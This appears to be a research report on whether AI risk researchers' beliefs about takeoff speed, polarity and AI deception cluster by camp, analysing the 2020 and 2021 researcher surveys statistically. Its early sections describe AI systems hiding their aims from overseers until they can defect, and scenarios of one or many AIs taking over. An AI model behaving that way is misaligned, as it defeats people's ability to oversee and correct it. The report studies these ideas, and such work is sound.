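# Do AI risk researchers' beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception cluster by camp?

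## The three beliefs, the alleged camps and what clustering would mean

AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. Researchers work in AI companies, universities, small non-profit institutes and grant-making foundations. Most think the danger is real enough to spend a career on, but they agree much less about how it would arise. Some of their longest-running disagreements are about how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether one system or many would end up with the power, and whether a dangerous AI would hide its aims from the people overseeing it.

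Observers often sort these researchers into two camps, one that supposedly expects a sudden leap, a single dominant AI and hidden hostile goals, and another that supposedly expects gradual progress, many AI systems and failures that build up. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists from around the end of 2025, Justen traces one lineage within AI safety to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and another to the funder Open Philanthropy, and reports "open wounds" between them. (Justen discloses that this funder, now called Coefficient Giving, supports his employer.) He also warns that views vary a lot within each group and that affiliation doesn't reveal a person's exact beliefs. Testing how well affiliation predicts beliefs requires defining both the beliefs and what would count as a camp.

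### The three beliefs

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, this takes days to months. For example, a laboratory's system might do the work of a competent engineer in March and by May design machines that no engineer can understand, while the wider economy looks as it did the year before. In a slow takeoff, which many writers prefer to call continuous, this takes years. Each year's systems are somewhat better than the last, many firms sell them, and by the time any system is vastly superhuman, AI already does much of the world's research and office work.

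"Slow" and "fast" takeoff have no fixed definitions. Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of the now standard method of training AI on human feedback, proposed an economic test in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which nobody alive has seen in the world economy. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is among the critiques of this kind of measure, and an AI could become far more capable inside a laboratory before economic output changed. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days and calls the criteria "generally ambiguous". A person who expects a six-week takeoff could therefore be classed as expecting a fast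 or a slow one, depending on the definition.

Polarity is whether one AI system, or its owner, gains decisive power (a unipolar outcome) or many share it (a multipolar one). Decisive power is usually called "decisive strategic advantage", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, defines in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". At the unipolar extreme, one project's AI can disable every rival's weapons and computers, and no coalition can stop it. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the multipolar extreme. Three to ten companies each train a large model, and all copies of a given model share its values and act as a faction. The factions make treaties with one another, while humans have little bargaining power. A million copies of one model could be counted as a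 million actors or as one, so two researchers who foresee the same world could label it differently.

Polarity matters for safety because it changes how many chances there are to get things right. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, begins from an imagined world in which each new human-level AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that it wants what its makers intended. If only one such AI ever takes power, the odds are one in ten. If ten share power and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%. (Whether one friendly system among nine others would save anybody is a further question.)

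Deception, which researchers also call scheming or deceptive alignment, means an AI hiding its aims from those who oversee it until it can act on them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how training could produce it. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wants influence for its own ends will score well because doing its job well gains it influence. It therefore makes itself useful and looks as harmless as it can until people could no longer recover from a mass failure of their machines, and then it stops cooperating. By contrast, in Alexander's most optimistic scenario, AI systems simply answer requests, and their failures are misunderstandings that users notice and correct.

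Many possible failures fall between these extremes. Christiano describes automated law enforcement that learns to reduce complaints by suppressing them, which gives citizens a false sense of security. Such a system misleads people, but it is not deceptive under the definition above, because it pursues the measure its makers gave it and conceals no separate aim. Christiano doubts that there is a clear line between a measure that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the measure. Answers to a survey question about "deception" will reflect some of this confusion if the survey doesn't define the term.

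Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff also includes an assumption about polarity. The opening of *Takeoff speeds* (2018) describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough "within a small group" and contrasts it with a continuous, distributed acceleration. That is a reasonable account of what futurists had been arguing about, but people who answer questions about speed with this definition in mind will show a correlation between their beliefs about speed and polarity that comes from the wording alone.

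### The two packages

Here, a package is a set of answers on takeoff, polarity and deception that people usually state together. A camp is a group of researchers who supposedly share both a package and an institutional or intellectual origin.

The sudden package is commonly attributed to Yudkowsky, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularised the subject, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes AI going from human level to vastly above it very quickly, perhaps because slightly superhuman AIs speed up the work, or perhaps because extra intelligence turns out to be easy to add. The result is one superintelligent AI, or a few, with far-future technology and untested goals. Since there could be a few, a sudden takeoff does not strictly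 require a single winner. Concealment fits this picture because an AI that expects to overpower everyone before long has good reason to behave until then.

The gradual package belongs, again by reputation, to Christiano and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By Justen's count, it has given more than $530 million to AI risk since 2016. Open Philanthropy lists Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, the Compute-Centric Framework (the "CCF" of Alexander's title), among its staff's key writings. Alexander describes the report's forecast as continuous but fast. People hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of near-human ability, and the steep part of the curve lasts three or four years. Christiano's version of the catastrophe has two parts. In one, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure and slowly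 loses the ability to pursue what it wants, possibly without any single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the other, many influence-seeking systems spread through the economy, and a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade in which they all stop behaving as intended.

The packages differ less on deception than the popular contrast suggests. Christiano's influence-seekers hide their aims just as the lone superintelligence does. The scenarios differ in how many such systems there are and what has to happen before they can safely defect. A yes-or-no question about whether AI systems will deceive their overseers might therefore show no difference between the camps, even if the camps were real and disagreed sharply about everything else. Takeoff speed seems to explain more of the difference. Christiano says that a fast enough takeoff would move his own expectations towards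 the stereotype of one AI surprising its creators, with the same basic problems playing out inside a laboratory.

Individual researchers don't fit neatly into these packages of beliefs either. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano, the standard example of a gradualist, still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a student's digest of debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano, treats their positions as opposite ends of a spectrum, which leaves open where everyone else stands. The camps' intellectual histories also overlap. Justen notes that Christiano was a prolific contributor to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog.

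### Correlated views and distinct groups

Anyone who asserts that the field has two camps is asserting at least three things, and each could be true while the others are false:

- Views correlate across individuals. People who give a high probability to fast takeoff also tend to give a high probability to a unipolar outcome, or to deception.
- People form distinct groups, with answers close together inside each group and a gap between one group and the next.
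- The groups follow lineage (the employers, mentors and founding texts through which people came to the subject) rather than each person's own assessment of the arguments.

In everyday talk about tribes, people treat these as the same thing. Justen defines a tribe as a group whose members see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel camaraderie, and share events, funders or forums. A group could meet most of these criteria even if many of its members' probability estimates overlapped heavily with those of the rival group.

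Two beliefs can be strongly correlated without dividing people into camps. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two answers rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Suppose ten people each give two probabilities, one for a fast takeoff and one for a unipolar outcome. The lowest pair of answers is (5%, 5%), the next is (15%, 15%), and so on up to (95%, 95%). The correlation is exactly 1, but the answers are evenly spaced, ten percentage points apart, so they give no reason to draw a border between two camps at any particular point.

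In another example, with ten different people, five answer (80%, 80%), (70%, 80%), (90%, 80%), (80%, 70%) and (80%, 90%). The other five have the same scatter around (20%, 20%). The correlation across all ten is about 0.96, but within each group of five it is zero. In the first group, for instance, the member who gives fast takeoff 90% and the member who gives it 70% both answer 80% on polarity. The correlation across all ten comes entirely from the distance between the two groups.

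The general rule is a short identity:

covariance across everyone = average covariance inside the groups + covariance of the group averages

Correlation is covariance scaled by the spread of the answers. If one group averages 80% on both questions, another group of equal size averages 20% on both, and the scatter within each group is purely random, the pooled correlation is 30² / (30² + s²), where 30 is half the distance between the group averages and s is the standard deviation of the scatter, both in percentage points. A scatter of 10 points gives a correlation of 0.9 and a scatter of 30 points gives 0.5, even though the correlation within each group is zero.

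Groups can also exist without any correlation. If equal numbers of people hold each of the four combinations of fast or slow takeoff with a unipolar or multipolar outcome, the correlation coefficient is zero, even though the sample contains four distinct groups. A single coefficient is therefore weak evidence about whether camps exist. Identifying camps requires looking at the full spread of answers to see whether few people fall in the middle.

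### Where a correlation could come from

If the beliefs do correlate, the most charitable explanation is that one supports another. Alexander calls continuous progress the key assumption of his multipolar stories, because it gives no single model the chance to seize a distant technological frontier. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, lays out this reasoning before disputing it. The argument is that sudden jumps in technology are rare, so rival projects will always be only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions will form to offset its lead. Kokotajlo held that a soft takeoff could still produce a single winner, which fits neither package, and he later wrote that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". Because people can examine and reject the inference from speed to polarity, the resulting correlation would probably be well below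 1.

Similar arguments link polarity to deception. Alexander considers an amnesty that rewards misaligned AIs for confessing. An AI that could take over the world alone would refuse, but one that could at best join one faction among many might accept. Someone who expects a multipolar world therefore has some reason to think concealment is less likely to last.

Two beliefs might instead rest on a shared assumption. In Alexander's illustration of the sudden package, an AI with an IQ of 100 costs $10,000 of computing and one with an IQ of 500 costs $50,000. If extra intelligence costs that little, AI could pass human level in one round of investment, and whoever paid for that round first would have an enormous lead. Here neither conclusion depends on the other. The two cases would differ in how people change their minds. If speed supports polarity, evidence about speed alone should shift a person's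 view on polarity, whereas if both views rest on a shared assumption, both should move when the assumption does.

The remaining explanations concern membership. People may join institutions that already agree with them. Open Philanthropy publishes its staff's writings on takeoff, and a researcher who finds them persuasive is presumably more likely to apply for a job there. Or people may defer to their colleagues after they join, holding a view because others hold it. Justen thinks that all the AI tribes have produced echo chambers and hero worship to some degree, though he offers no measurements. Bergal interviewed relatively optimistic researchers for AI Impacts and reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that many did not feel they understood MIRI's views well. This is a little evidence for these explanations, because people can hardly have rejected on the merits a case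 they have not understood, though they may still have good reasons of their own for believing something else.

Researchers at the same employer may agree because they chose to work with like-minded people or because they adopted their colleagues' views after joining. A one-off survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters to the charge that camps follow lineage rather than argument. A researcher who thought the matter through and then joined like-minded colleagues has not deferred to anyone. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what people believed before they joined.

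### The check inside a camp

We can partly test whether argument contributes to the correlation by computing it separately within each camp and comparing the results with the pooled figure. If a fast takeoff is a reason to expect a single winner, then within a camp that leans towards fast takeoff, members who put its probability at 95% should on average expect a unipolar outcome more strongly than those who put it at 65%. Camp membership alone produces no such gradient, as in the two groups of five above.

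A clear correlation between the beliefs within camps would be evidence that camp membership does not fully explain the clustering. It would not show that one belief supports another, because the correlation could also come from a shared assumption, a questionnaire whose wording mixes speed with polarity, or smaller groups within a camp that each have their own way of thinking.

A correlation near zero is harder to interpret. If every member of a camp accepts the same argument from the same premises, they will all give nearly the same answers, leaving too little variation for a correlation to detect the argument's influence. A milder form of this problem is range restriction, where a correlation weakens because the sample leaves out people at one end of the scale. Suppose probabilities of fast takeoff are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the field, and their correlation with polarity is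 0.6. If a sample includes only people above 50%, the spread halves and the correlation drops to about 0.35, although each extra point on takeoff still raises the expected answer on polarity by as much as before. Comparing slopes instead of correlations corrects for this particular distortion.

The relationship between beliefs within a camp can be misleading if people join because of their combined views. Suppose an institute attracts only people whose probabilities for takeoff and polarity add up to at least 140%. Someone at 50% on takeoff would need at least 90% on polarity to join, while someone at 90% on takeoff would need only 50%. Inside the institute, the two beliefs could look unrelated or even opposed, even if they support each other in the wider field.

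Small samples also make correlations within a camp hard to estimate. With twelve respondents in a camp and a measured correlation of 0.35, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.77, which is compatible with both no correlation and a very strong one. A survey would need roughly sixty people in each camp to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.35 from zero.

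## The 2020 survey of which catastrophe scenarios researchers expect

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 people working on AI safety or governance to put probabilities on scenarios that resemble the two packages. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports that 75 responded, a rate of 56%. Even if those 75 had split evenly into two camps, each camp would be too small to estimate correlations within it precisely. Surveys of these specialists are still rare. As of May 2023, AI Impacts knew of only two on the risks of advanced AI, compared with six of AI experts (*AI Risk Surveys*, 2023). Clarke also said publicly whether people's answers about different scenarios correlated, which is close to asking whether their views come in packages.

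### What respondents had to estimate

Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. This meant extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, either of which different decisions about AI would have prevented. Given that assumption, they estimated how likely each of five scenarios was, with a sixth option for everything else. The team chose these five because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions.

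| Scenario | Description given to respondents | Speed | One AI or many | Hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | "A single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity" quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value | Fast | One | Not stated |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces multiple AIs that seek influence. Once capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence for good | Not stated | Many | Not stated |
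| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", and humans permanently lose some influence. Cases that also fit "Superintelligence" or part 2 do not count | Not stated | Many | Not stated |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe through deliberate human acts, and would not have done so without AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
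| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose, outside a war of the kind above | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The "Superintelligence" scenario is close to the sudden package. The team later thought it was a mistake to name it after Bostrom's book, which describes many other scenarios. Parts 1 and 2 come from Christiano's essay. Neither description specifies a speed, but respondents who knew the essay probably assumed gradual progress in both.

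The estimates assume a catastrophe, so they do not measure how people expect takeoff to go. A researcher can give "Superintelligence" a higher probability than a colleague does while thinking a fast takeoff much less likely. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance to a fast takeoff with a single winner. She thinks such a takeoff would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and any other future a 30% chance. Her chance of catastrophe is then 5% from fast takeoff and 15% from all other futures, so she should give "Superintelligence" 25%. A colleague gives the fast takeoff only a 10% chance, but thinks it would have a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, and any other future about a 3.3% chance. His figures are 9% and 3%, so he should answer 75%.

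One reader asked whether the definition of the catastrophe also covered a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but didn't know whether respondents had understood this.

### The answers

The median probabilities for the five scenarios were similar, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher (15% to 18% for the five, 25% for "other") because a minority gave very high probabilities. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or more. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

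Individual respondents did favour some scenarios over others. Of the 75 respondents, 64% assigned a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and 89% did so for at least two. But they had little confidence in their estimates. The median respondent chose 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about a fair die).

The answers for "Superintelligence" suggest that an even split in the field is unlikely. A quarter of respondents gave it 5% or less, and three quarters gave it 20% or less. If the sudden-takeoff camp consists of people who think this scenario accounts for more than 20% of AI catastrophes, it made up at most about a quarter of the sample.

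Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This counts against the idea that people simply keep the views they arrived with, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they left the sudden camp. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may just have come to think some other disaster would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. They also note that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who joined in 2014 knowing one detailed story about AI catastrophe would have had to give it a lower probability as more stories appeared, even if nothing about it had come to seem wrong. And if every respondent had lowered their probability by the same number of points, the correlations between scenarios would not have changed.

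### How polarised the answers could be

Clarke and colleagues measure the spread of answers by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean answer. As a benchmark, they use six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. On any one option, a sixth of respondents would answer 100% and the rest 0%, so the mean would be about 17%. Those who answered 100% would be 83 points from the mean and the others 17 points, which averages about 28 points across all respondents. The actual figures were between 9 and 18 points, with 13 for "Superintelligence".

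So the respondents were not split into six camps, each certain of one scenario. Nobody claims that they were, and the results are compatible with much milder camps. If a fifth of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 50% and everyone else gave it 9%, the mean would be about 17% and the mean absolute deviation about 13 points, almost exactly as in the survey. Most people would call that fifth a camp, since its members would think the classic story as likely as all the other routes to catastrophe combined, while everyone else would think it unlikely.

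This example doesn't match the survey's other figures, because it would put both quartiles at 9% when they were 5% and 20%. A more scattered set of twenty hypothetical answers does match: 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 40, 40, 40 and 70%. The mean is 16%, the median is 10%, the quartiles are 5% and 20%, and the mean absolute deviation is 13 points. These figures agree with the published results for "Superintelligence", yet nobody answers between 20% and 40%, so the top four respondents form a small camp separate from the rest.

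If the last four answers were instead 25, 35, 50 and 80%, they would add up to the same total, so none of those statistics would change. But the gap would be gone, and the answers would thin out towards the top. The published figures are therefore equally consistent with a field that has a distinct minority camp and a field that doesn't, and we would need the individual answers to tell which is right.

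Answers would vary widely even if there were no camps. Suppose each person's six answers were the lengths of the pieces of a stick of length 100, broken at five random points. These people would have no shared opinions and form no groups. On any one option, their mean absolute deviation would be about 11 points, the median answer about 13%, and the quartiles about 6% and 24%. The real answers for "Superintelligence" are very close to that. The researchers did have somewhat firmer preferences than this model predicts, since at most about half of the people in it would give three or more scenarios 10% or less. But the disagreement that the team emphasises is about as large as it would be if everyone had their own separate view, so it is not much evidence of camps.

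### The correlations between scenarios

When the team published its results in June 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked in the comments whether there were any strong correlations between the scenarios that respondents considered more likely. Three days later, Clarke posted an image of the coefficients for each pair of scenarios and wrote that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". His sentence doesn't give their sizes or signs.

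This is the most direct evidence on the subject, and it seems at first to count against the packages. If researchers mostly chose between a sudden story and a gradual one, those who gave "Superintelligence" a high probability should have given both of Christiano's scenarios low ones, and those who favoured one of Christiano's scenarios should have favoured the other. Packages this strong would probably have produced at least one strong correlation, so Clarke's answer is good evidence against them. It is much less informative about weaker packages, or about whether people form groups.

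Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Answers that have to add up to 100% tend to correlate negatively, whatever people believe, because anyone who gives more to one option has less left for the others. The size of this effect is easy to work out. If the total is always 100%, the variance of the total is zero. The variance of a total is also the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. With six options there are fifteen pairs, so if each answer has the same variance *v* and the average correlation is *r*,

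0 = 6*v* + 30*rv*

which gives *r* = −0.2. The stick-breakers, whose opinions have no structure at all, would show a correlation of −0.2 between every pair of options.

If the field were split into six fully polarised camps, with every person certain of one scenario and ruling out the others, all fifteen correlations would also be weak. Weak correlations are therefore compatible both with no camps and with the most extreme camps the questionnaire allows.

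The questionnaire probably didn't require the probabilities to total 100%. Respondents could leave scenarios blank, and they seem to have picked each probability from a list of options. The published means add up to between 100% and 115%, which is consistent with a fixed total but doesn't show that there was one. While testing the survey, the team wavered on whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. Some respondents pointed out that the final versions overlapped, and in 2023 Clarke gave the overlap as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the numbers.

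Still, the five scenarios and "other" together cover every possible catastrophe, so a respondent who wanted to be consistent and saw little overlap would have kept the total near 100%. The wording of part 1 pushes its correlation with part 2 further down, because it excludes any case that also fits part 2. A gradualist may expect people to lose control slowly, as in part 1, and then to lose everything when the machines fail together, as in part 2. That person has to count the whole sequence under part 2 and give part 1 a low probability. The two scenarios could therefore correlate negatively even among people who accept Christiano's entire account. For the same reason, a correlation of zero would be weak evidence that people who believe one tend to believe the other.

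Moderately distinct camps would also produce only weak correlations. Suppose that a quarter of respondents average 34% on "Superintelligence" and 7% on part 2, while the rest average 10% and 19%. The overall mean for both scenarios is then 16%, in line with the survey. If answers vary randomly within each camp, the covariance is ¼ × ¾ × 24 × −12, or −54. A mean absolute deviation of 13 points usually goes with a standard deviation of roughly 17, and if both scenarios have that spread, the correlation is −54 / 17², or about −0.19. This is no stronger than arithmetic alone could produce, even though the small camp gives "Superintelligence" more than three times the probability that the rest do.

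Uncertainty would weaken the correlations further. People who rate their confidence at 2 out of 6 might well give different numbers if they answered again a week later. If half the variance in each answer is such noise, a correlation of −0.5 between people's settled views will show up as −0.25.

The team had asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke thought the correlations could be stronger without this rule. The team had also tried to limit the survey to people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. These rules make sense for collecting informed judgements, but they would have excluded some of the people most likely to have adopted a whole set of views from a mentor or a book without thinking much about each one. If the camps are mostly a product of deference, the survey would have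 understated them.

The rule about an hour's thought also means that each correlation is calculated only from people who answered both questions, who may number fewer than 75. If 60 people answered both, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.25.

### Two beliefs in one answer

Even strong and precise correlations between these scenarios would not show whether beliefs about takeoff speed go with beliefs about polarity. The "Superintelligence" scenario requires a quick rise in capability, a single AI system and hostile goals, and respondents gave one number for the combination. One respondent might think that an AI catastrophe would almost certainly follow a fast takeoff, but would involve a single dominant system only one time in six. Another might think that a single system would almost certainly be responsible, but that the takeoff would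 be fast only one time in six. Both would answer about 15%, even though they disagree about both speed and polarity.

To tell whether two beliefs go together, we need to know how often people hold one without the other. The survey had no named scenario for a slow takeoff that ends with a single winner, which Kokotajlo had defended the year before, or for a fast takeoff that produces many powerful systems. Respondents who expected either of these had to choose the nearest description or "other scenarios", whereas those who held one of the two packages had options written for them.

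"Other scenarios" had the highest median of the six options, and half the respondents gave it at least 20%. Some of them described these scenarios in free-form comments. According to Clarke and colleagues, most of the scenarios had never had a public write-up, and researchers had explored the rest in less detail than the five on the list. This suggests that a fair number of researchers thought the well-known scenarios were incomplete. It doesn't show how many of them expected unusual combinations of speed and polarity, because "other" could mean any scenario not on the list.

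The survey had no separate question about deception. AI systems hide their aims in both part 2 and the usual telling of "Superintelligence", but the questionnaire's descriptions of these scenarios leave this out. A respondent who was sure that dangerous AI systems would hide their goals might therefore give both scenarios high probabilities, whatever they thought about polarity.

Views on deception could then cancel out views on polarity. Take four respondents:

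| Expects AI to hide its aims? | Expects one AI or many? | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One | 28% | 16% |
| Yes | Many | 16% | 28% |
| No | One | 16% | 4% |
| No | Many | 4% | 16% |

Someone who expects concealment gives each scenario 12 percentage points more than someone who doesn't expect it but has the same view of polarity. Someone who expects a single AI gives 12 points more to "Superintelligence" and 12 points less to part 2 than someone who expects many AIs but has the same view of concealment. These differences are large compared with the average answer of 16%, yet the correlation between the two scenarios is exactly zero.

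A link between polarity and deception could also exist without showing up in these numbers. If every respondent matched either the first or the last row, everyone who expected one AI would expect it to hide its aims, and no one who expected many AIs would expect them to. The correlation between the two scenarios would still be zero, because both groups would give part 2 the same answer. Three separate questions about takeoff speed, polarity and deception would have tested for packages of beliefs much better than five about whole stories, but the team wanted to know which stories deserved more research.

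### Who replied, and who can see the data

The team wrote to some independent researchers and to researchers at a dozen organisations, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's group at Oxford), and policy centres such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The list did not include OpenAI or DeepMind, where many researchers were working on the safety of the most advanced systems of the time.

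The list nominally covers both of the lineages people usually have in mind, but the survey reached few people from one of them. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, one worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of the 27 who did so in a survey that Bensinger ran himself. Another 32 respondents to the 2020 survey named no employer, so there may have been more from MIRI. But if there were only one or two, the survey can hardly show whether MIRI researchers' views differ from everyone else's. Having so few of them would also weaken any correlation across the field by narrowing the range of views in the sample (range restriction).

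Alexander, who saw the unpublished full paper, reports in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that respondents in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried slightly more about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. He found the graphs hard to read and put the difference at something like 10% against 15%. That gap is large in relative terms, but if two equally large groups differ by 5 points and the answers have a standard deviation of 17, group membership explains only about 2% of the variance. Most of the disagreement must then have been between people who did the same kind of work. Deference is not needed to explain the gap, since people presumably go into policy partly because they worry about war and misuse.

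Clarke later described several problems with the survey's design. The most serious for this report is that the questions asked for precise probabilities of things the team could not define precisely. He suspected that even respondents who were happy with the list of scenarios had different ideas about which details had to hold for a scenario to count. One person might take "quickly" to mean a few years, and another a weekend. The people running the survey can miss such differences because they see only the numbers, which they average as if everyone had answered the same question. If the differences are random, they add noise and weaken the correlations. But colleagues may have learned to read a phrase the same way, which could make their institution look like a camp because of its vocabulary. Clarke concluded that the team should have asked more free-form questions and considered interviews.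 Several readers had told them that the answers to the survey's two free-form questions were the most interesting part of the results.

The team did not preregister the survey, that is, commit in advance to specific hypotheses and ways of testing them. According to Clarke, they mostly hoped something interesting would emerge from the data, and their first attempt at conclusions turned out to be flawed. This matters less for the medians and quartiles, which only describe what people answered. It would matter more for any claim about clusters, because an analyst who tries enough ways of dividing 75 people into groups will eventually find one that looks convincing.

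People outside the team can't easily make that attempt, because the team promised respondents that only its three members would see the raw answers. Clarke says this promise became frustrating when they wanted help with the analysis. In 2021 the team offered to share a fuller version of the results with people who explained what they wanted it for. But the individual answers, which would show whether there is a gap like the one between 20% and 40% in the example above, remained confidential.

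## Surveys that compare views across employers and professions

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He published the answers without names but included each respondent's employer if they had given one. Readers of *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) can therefore check whether colleagues answered alike and whether anyone fell in the middle, which the confidential data from the 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios do not allow.

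### Employers and the level of risk

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He reached five other groups through a contact in each: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people replied, a response rate of about 38%. His two questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first as a result of humanity doing too little technical AI safety research, and second as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

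Neither question mentions takeoff, polarity or deception, so the answers can't show whether views on those three come in packages. They can show how well an employer's name predicts a related belief. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians 20% and 30%. For the second question, Bensinger also worked out figures for some of the groups:

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
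| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

The five MIRI answers had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, so the lowest was between 60% and 70%. The five add up to 400 points. The top two account for at most 200 and the middle one for 70, which leaves at least 130 for the bottom two, and neither of those can be above 70. Half of the other respondents who named an employer answered 26% or less.

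The MIRI respondents gave similar answers, but no gap separated their answers from everyone else's. Bensinger's write-up prints many of the individual answers, either next to a respondent's comment or in a list of duplicates. At least eight people answered above 60% on the second question, and at least three of them did not say they worked at MIRI, though they may have. At least seven more answered between 40% and 56%. The printed answers run from 2% to 96%, with no gap larger than 10 points.

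At FHI, at least four people answered at or near 10% to both questions. A fifth answered 10% and 15%, and one of the institute's technical safety researchers answered 20% and 40%. FHI was Bostrom's institute, and people commonly credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the same set of views, including a sudden takeoff. Yet the answers from FHI and MIRI were near opposite ends of the range, at least on how likely things are to go wrong, which suggests that a founding text did not fix the beliefs of everyone it influenced.

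The five MIRI respondents among the 27 who named an employer can have a large effect on a correlation. If answers within MIRI and within the rest each have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 52-point gap between the two groups' averages accounts for about half of the total variance. If those five had also been 52 points above everyone else on the chance of a fast takeoff, the pooled correlation would be about 0.5, even with no link between the two beliefs inside either group. In the 2020 survey, one respondent among 43 said they worked at MIRI, and the same pattern there would produce a correlation of only 0.13. The weak correlations of 2020 and a strong correlation in another sample could therefore come from the same field, depending on how many people from MIRI replied.

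The MIRI figures may be unreliable. Bensinger pointed out that his job at MIRI and his known pessimism might have affected who replied and what they said. He found little sign that his colleagues were more willing to respond, since they made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of those who named an employer. But of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey, twelve either didn't reply or left the employer field blank.

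Different readings of the wording could also change an answer substantially. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but added that it might be 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if they had taken the phrase about what deployers wanted literally. The first respondent's 35-point difference is two thirds of the gap between MIRI and the other named employers. As in the 2020 survey, some of that gap could arise because colleagues read the question the same way.

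In 2017, Bensinger had made a prediction about something close to the first question: at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put the risk above 10%. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) did so. Several of the others answered exactly 10% or very close to it, so the choice of threshold matters. Still, Bensinger, who worked at one of these organisations, had overestimated how far researchers at the others shared his worry, and the camps' reputations rest largely on impressions of this kind.

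In that group, 10 of the 15 technical safety researchers gave answers above 10%, compared with one of the four who did only strategy. Two of those four strategists were the FHI researchers who answered near 10%, and the sample is too small to tell whether the strategists were less worried because of their profession or their employer.

A few respondents touched on the packages unprompted in their comments. The respondent who answered 98% and 96% expected "instant death" and machines making paperclips. A respondent at 10% and 5% was thinking partly of failures to coordinate, including nuclear war and the "production web", a scenario in which many companies' automated systems gradually run the economy beyond human control. These two fit the stereotypes well. Another respondent, at 26% and 66%, was in the pessimistic half but had a multipolar worry, fearing that safe systems might always be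 less capable and that competition would then lead to doom. Respondents with high estimates also left more comments, so the comments are a poor guide to how common each scenario is across the field.

### Two worldviews among AI experts

Nearly all of Bensinger's respondents had made AI risk a large part of their work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts in general, including a few safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About 9% of those who gave a profession worked on AI safety. Most of these had come through the ERA fellowship, a training programme in Cambridge that also funded Field's project, so any difference between safety researchers and the rest could just as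 easily come from the fellowship as from the profession.

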